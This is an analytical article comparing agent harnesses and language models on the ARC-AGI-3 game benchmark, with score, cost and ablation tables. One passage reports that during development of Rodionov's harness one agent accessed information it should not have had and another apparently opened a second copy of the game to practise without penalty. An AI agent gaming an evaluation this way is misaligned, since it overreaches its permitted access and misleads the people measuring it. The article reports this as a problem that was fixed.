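Without the uncertainty calculations, the score with Opus 4.8 fell from 78.4% to 58.2%, and the number of completed games fell from 20 to 12. In nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, Courtis and colleagues found that the full system had discovered 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449. Each version's programs explained over 96% of the effects it had discovered, so the reduced version's main problem was a lack of evidence. A bonus for gaining information usually lowered the score in AXIOM's games, but seeking information is more valuable in ARC-AGI-3, where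 a player can't win without finding certain rules.

Courtis and colleagues gave several versions of the system the same evidence from one game and compared their predictions. The best version described the game in terms of objects but could write rules that covered several of them together. The worst had to write a separate set of rules for each type of object, and these were hard to fit and repair because many effects involved several objects at once. This was a test on a single game, but it's a good example of built-in knowledge that helps until designers impose it too strictly.

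### Large gains on the public games

In spring 2026, language models could hardly play these games without help. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports semi-private scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The official harness gave the models no tools for running code.

Courtis and colleagues report that OPINE-World raised Opus 4.8 from 1.5% to 78.4%. These scores appear to come from different sets of games, because the 78.4% is from the public games, while 1.5% is also the model's official semi-private score. This probably makes little difference. Zeng and colleagues tested four model configurations, including Opus 4.8, on the public games with the official harness, and the lowest score was 1.2%.

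A more serious difficulty is that the official harness is a very weak baseline. Zeng and colleagues also ran the models in Claude Code and Codex, the ordinary coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI, which let a model keep notes and run programs. These are the results on the 25 public games:

| Model | Ordinary coding tool | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
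| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, scored 13.3% on these games with the official harness. An ordinary coding tool added 49 points, and Schema added another 34. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from a tool that was not designed for unfamiliar games. Schema's 34 points are still a large gain for the same model. With Fable 5, Schema completed every game in fewer actions than the human baseline.

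Schema first became known for slightly different figures. Hacker News commenter westurner quoted the July announcement as giving 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99% for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) points out that these scores came from repeating the games that had gone badly and keeping the better attempt. Each score in the table is for a single model configuration, which makes the scores easier to compare.

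Other harnesses produced similar gains. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that one called NOOA raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 85.1%. Courtis and colleagues list NOOA at 50.2% with the older GPT-5.5, so the choice of model also mattered a lot. Separating the two effects required varying the harness and the model independently.

### Rodionov's experiment

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, summer 2026) examined which of the several kinds of structure in Rodionov's earlier harness helped. The harness was simpler than Schema or OPINE-World. A single Codex agent did all the thinking and programming, while a small outer program sent it standard instructions at each new level and asked it to analyse each failed attempt.

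Rodionov made four versions, each adding something to the one before:

- The *notes* version had to keep a description of the game in words.
- The *program* version also had to keep a working program of the game and a planner.
- The *simplification* version also received regular instructions to replace special cases with general rules.
- The *verification* version also had to reproduce every recorded screen exactly, and came with templates and checking tools for doing so.

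All four could write and run code whenever they liked. The notes version just didn't have to maintain a simulator.

Each version played the 25 public games once with each combination of two models and two effort levels. Rodionov then reran two versions with GPT-5.6 Sol in a slightly improved harness.

| Model and effort | Notes | Program | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
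| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | – | – | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | – | – | 98.8% |

The model and its level of effort affected scores far more than the method did. In the main experiment, a better model with more effort raised the notes version's score from 34% to 73%, while going from notes to full verification added between 2 and 13 points. Full verification scored highest in every row. Having to maintain a program didn't reliably help by itself, and it lowered GPT-5.5's score at both levels of effort.

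Verification was also expensive. Rodionov weighted tokens by price, and by that measure the verification version used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many as the notes version in the main experiment. With GPT-5.5, the notes version at extra-high effort scored 72.5% using 68 million weighted tokens, while the verification version at high effort scored 65.6% using 205 million. At least in this case, a developer would have done better to raise the model's reasoning effort than to add verification.

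With GPT-5.6 Sol, verification still reduced the number of actions needed, replacing experience with computation. At maximum effort, the notes version completed all 183 levels in 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baseline. The verification version needed only 7,758 actions but used more than three times as many weighted tokens.

This is the most informative experiment on the question, but Rodionov ran each combination only once, so one unlucky game can shift the average. In the game r11l, the verification version with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort got stuck and scored under 5%, while the notes version scored 91%. A score of 91% there would have raised the verification average by more than 3 points, more than its whole lead in that row. The verification version also received extra tools and templates, so the exact checks may not explain all of its advantage.

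The four versions also don't cover every useful kind of structure, and none has OPINE-World's method for choosing what to try. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, OPINE-World scored 84.3%, compared with 65.6% for Rodionov's verification version. The two harnesses differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that a designer can still add a lot by guiding what the agent tries.

But Rodionov's notes version makes Schema's lead look smaller. Zeng and colleagues got 62.3% from GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at maximum effort. Rodionov got 96.0% with the same model, effort level and games, also in Codex, without requiring a program. Part of Schema's advantage over Codex may therefore come from fairly ordinary things, such as reminding the agent to write down what it has learned and to think about why it failed.

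A harness for these experiments also has to prevent cheating. In early development, one of Rodionov's agents accessed information it shouldn't have had, and another apparently opened a second copy of the game to practise without penalty. Rodionov fixed both problems before the experiment, removed the games' names, and cut off the agents' internet access.

### Memory without a required model

On 29 July, OpenAI offered a much simpler explanation for the low official scores. The harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about 40 screens.

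OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one action to the next and summaries replaced the deleted history, a technique called compaction. The public score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as many tokens. Neither setting is specific to games or objects, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored officially. However, Opus 5's score comes from the semi-private games, which seem to be harder. Sol officially scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Chollet replied to OpenAI that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unfair, but was acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

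PRO-LONG, a harness by Alexis Fox and colleagues, saves every screen, action and result in one log, which the agent searches with ordinary programming tools. It doesn't require the agent to write a model of the game, although Lehmann and colleagues note that agents sometimes did so anyway. With Fable 5, PRO-LONG scored 94.6% on the public games in a single pass, not far below Schema's 99.2% with the same model.

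The searchable log was also cheaper. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that PRO-LONG used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness with similar scores. Strands Agents adopted the method for its own product, so it has an interest in these figures. NVIDIA reports 100% on the public games for AVO, a general-purpose agent running on Opus 5. AVO's developers deliberately left out a separate layer for modelling the games.

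### GPT-6 Astra and its private notation

The best official result so far came in September, when ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games using two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, much as OpenAI had recommended.

| Reasoning effort | Standard, score | Provider Adapter, score | Standard, cost | Provider Adapter, cost |
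|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The score depended heavily on effort with the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when effort was set to "none". That setting presumably leaves little reasoning to preserve, so compaction may have been at least as important as the retained reasoning. In both harnesses, the model had to work out the games without software for stating or checking hypotheses.

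Yet Astra did state hypotheses. Its notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted, and which actions to take in which order, in a shorthand it made up for each game. In one game with adjustable mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 identify mechanisms by colour. In another, a single line recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and facing direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. ARC Prize describes these notes as compact symbolic world models.

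Astra went further when ARC Prize put it in PRO-LONG, where it could run code. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what it saw. This is close to the procedure Schema's designers had laid out.

The evidence doesn't quite show that Astra succeeded because it had learned to build explicit models. Astra did much worse with the Standard harness, which relies on the readable notes. With the Provider Adapter, it also had reasoning that ARC Prize couldn't read, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that reasoning used the same shorthand.

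Familiarity with the benchmark may also have helped. Zeng and colleagues list the models' training cutoff dates. Of the models with official scores in their table, only Opus 5 and Astra have training data from after the launch of ARC-AGI-3, and these two have by far the highest scores. The semi-private games are unpublished, but a model could have learned from the public games what sort of rules to expect. The two models are also newer and probably stronger for other reasons.

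Astra was still expensive. Its 99.9% result cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

### On a single graphics processor

The ARC-AGI-3 contest tests a different combination of model and harness. Entries have to run offline for at most nine hours on one graphics processor, which rules out the largest models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives scores on the contest's hidden games for three systems:

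| System | Score |
|---|---|
| SARBLOH | 16.53% |
| Duck | 1.21% |
| Reki | 0.87% |

The paper argues that perception limits performance in these games more than planning does. SARBLOH's lead over Duck shows that system design can make a big difference even on limited hardware. But SARBLOH still scores far below the large commercial models, whereas the winner of the ARC-AGI-2 contest solved 91% of that contest's puzzles offline.

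Duck is deliberately simple. Lehmann and colleagues describe it as a local model that writes and runs short pieces of Python. Frieder's agent for the same contest is more structured and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. That kind of structure doesn't always help smaller models. Faisal reports on an early prize-winner built on an open model with about 120 billion weights. Its author had added extra machinery, but the best run had all of it switched off. The author also found that scores on the public games didn't reliably predict the contest score, which is a reason for caution about every public result in this field.

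A single run can't show that the machinery was harmful in general, but Rodionov found something similar. The simplification version scored lower than the program version only with the weakest combination of model and effort. A procedure for revising hypotheses may not help much if the model can't form good ones.

### The standings in December

By the start of December 2026, the public games no longer separated the leading systems. In the most recent comparison, Lehmann and colleagues tested four policies for using their harness, Tycho, which gives the agent a full record of the game and the means to build an executable model. The agent played without having to build a model, built one itself, or asked a second agent to build one; under the fourth policy, the harness triggered a repair whenever a check failed.

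In July, with Opus 4.8, asking a second agent worked best, scoring 88.5%. Automatic repair scored only 83.1%, although its programs reproduced past screens much more accurately. A program can predict every movement on the screen without identifying the goal, and an agent may neglect the game while perfecting its program.

In a later update, they ran each policy three times with two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, and two from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Every combination of language model and policy now averaged at least 98.68%, even when the policy didn't require an executable model. The combinations still differed in cost and in how many actions they used. The two GPT models used fewer actions when they had an executable model. The Claude models, which didn't build one unprompted, used fewer actions with automatic repair.

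The price fell even faster than the scores rose. In the summer, Opus 5 reached 100% in Tycho with 6,641 actions for $2,986. Less than four months later, GPT-6.2 Sol reached 100% with 6,626 actions for about $31, or $1.24 per game. That is less than the human testers cost, but the public games had been online for about eight months by then, and the new models' training data may have included them.

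### Did the models absorb the structure or outgrow it?

In the summer, harnesses with explicit hypotheses had the highest scores. By September, Astra was writing symbolic models of the games without a harness prompting it to, and when it had access to code, it built its own planners and checks. One possible reading is that the harness designers were right about what an intelligent player has to do, and the newer models have learned to do it.

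The other reading is that scale made explicit models unnecessary. Rodionov's notes version reached 96% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and AVO reached 100% with Opus 5. In Tycho, the newest models do about equally well whether or not an explicit model is required.

The results for the second reading are weaker than they look, because agents that weren't required to build a model of the game may have built one anyway. Rodionov's notes version and the Tycho agents with no required model could all write and run code, so some of them may have built small simulators when they needed them. Astra's 99.9% shows that a player can do without executable programs, but Astra may still have relied on explicit hypotheses in its hidden reasoning. A test to decide between the readings would have to stop a strong model from writing such hypotheses anywhere, including in its hidden reasoning, and check whether it plays worse.

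Specialised harnesses lost most of their value on these games within months. This fits Sutton's account of built-in knowledge rather well, except that Schema and Tycho had very little knowledge of the games built in. They left the language model to work out the objects and rules, and supplied ways to test its ideas. Sutton recommends building in methods of discovery like these. OPINE-World, which did have objects built in, worked best when the rules could ignore the boundaries between them. The general memory settings are also part of a harness, and Astra scored 37 points lower without them.

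The specialised harness still helps on harder tasks. Zeng and colleagues tested Astra on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. Of the 21 public games, it completed this many:

| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11 | 19 |
| High | 16 | 20 |
| Maximum | 19 | 21 |

Schema's lead over the basic harness shrank from eight games to two as Astra's reasoning effort increased, partly because there were no more games to win. More reasoning provided much of the same benefit as Schema, but Schema at medium effort matched the basic harness at maximum effort.

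Agents still have plenty of room for improvement on MazeBench, a 3D world with 256 rooms and 100 gems. After 20,673 actions, Astra had collected 30 gems with Schema and 23 in Codex, using a similar number of tokens. Both agents had visited 95 rooms after 10,000 actions, and Schema pulled ahead only later. By about 20,000 actions, Schema's program had 2,012 lines, while the notes of a version that used prose had 6,133. In one room, the agent learned that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it used that rule to plan a 38-step route through a new ice maze, and every prediction was right. This was one long run, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but it suggests that explicit programs are most useful when an agent has to remember and reuse what it learned much earlier.
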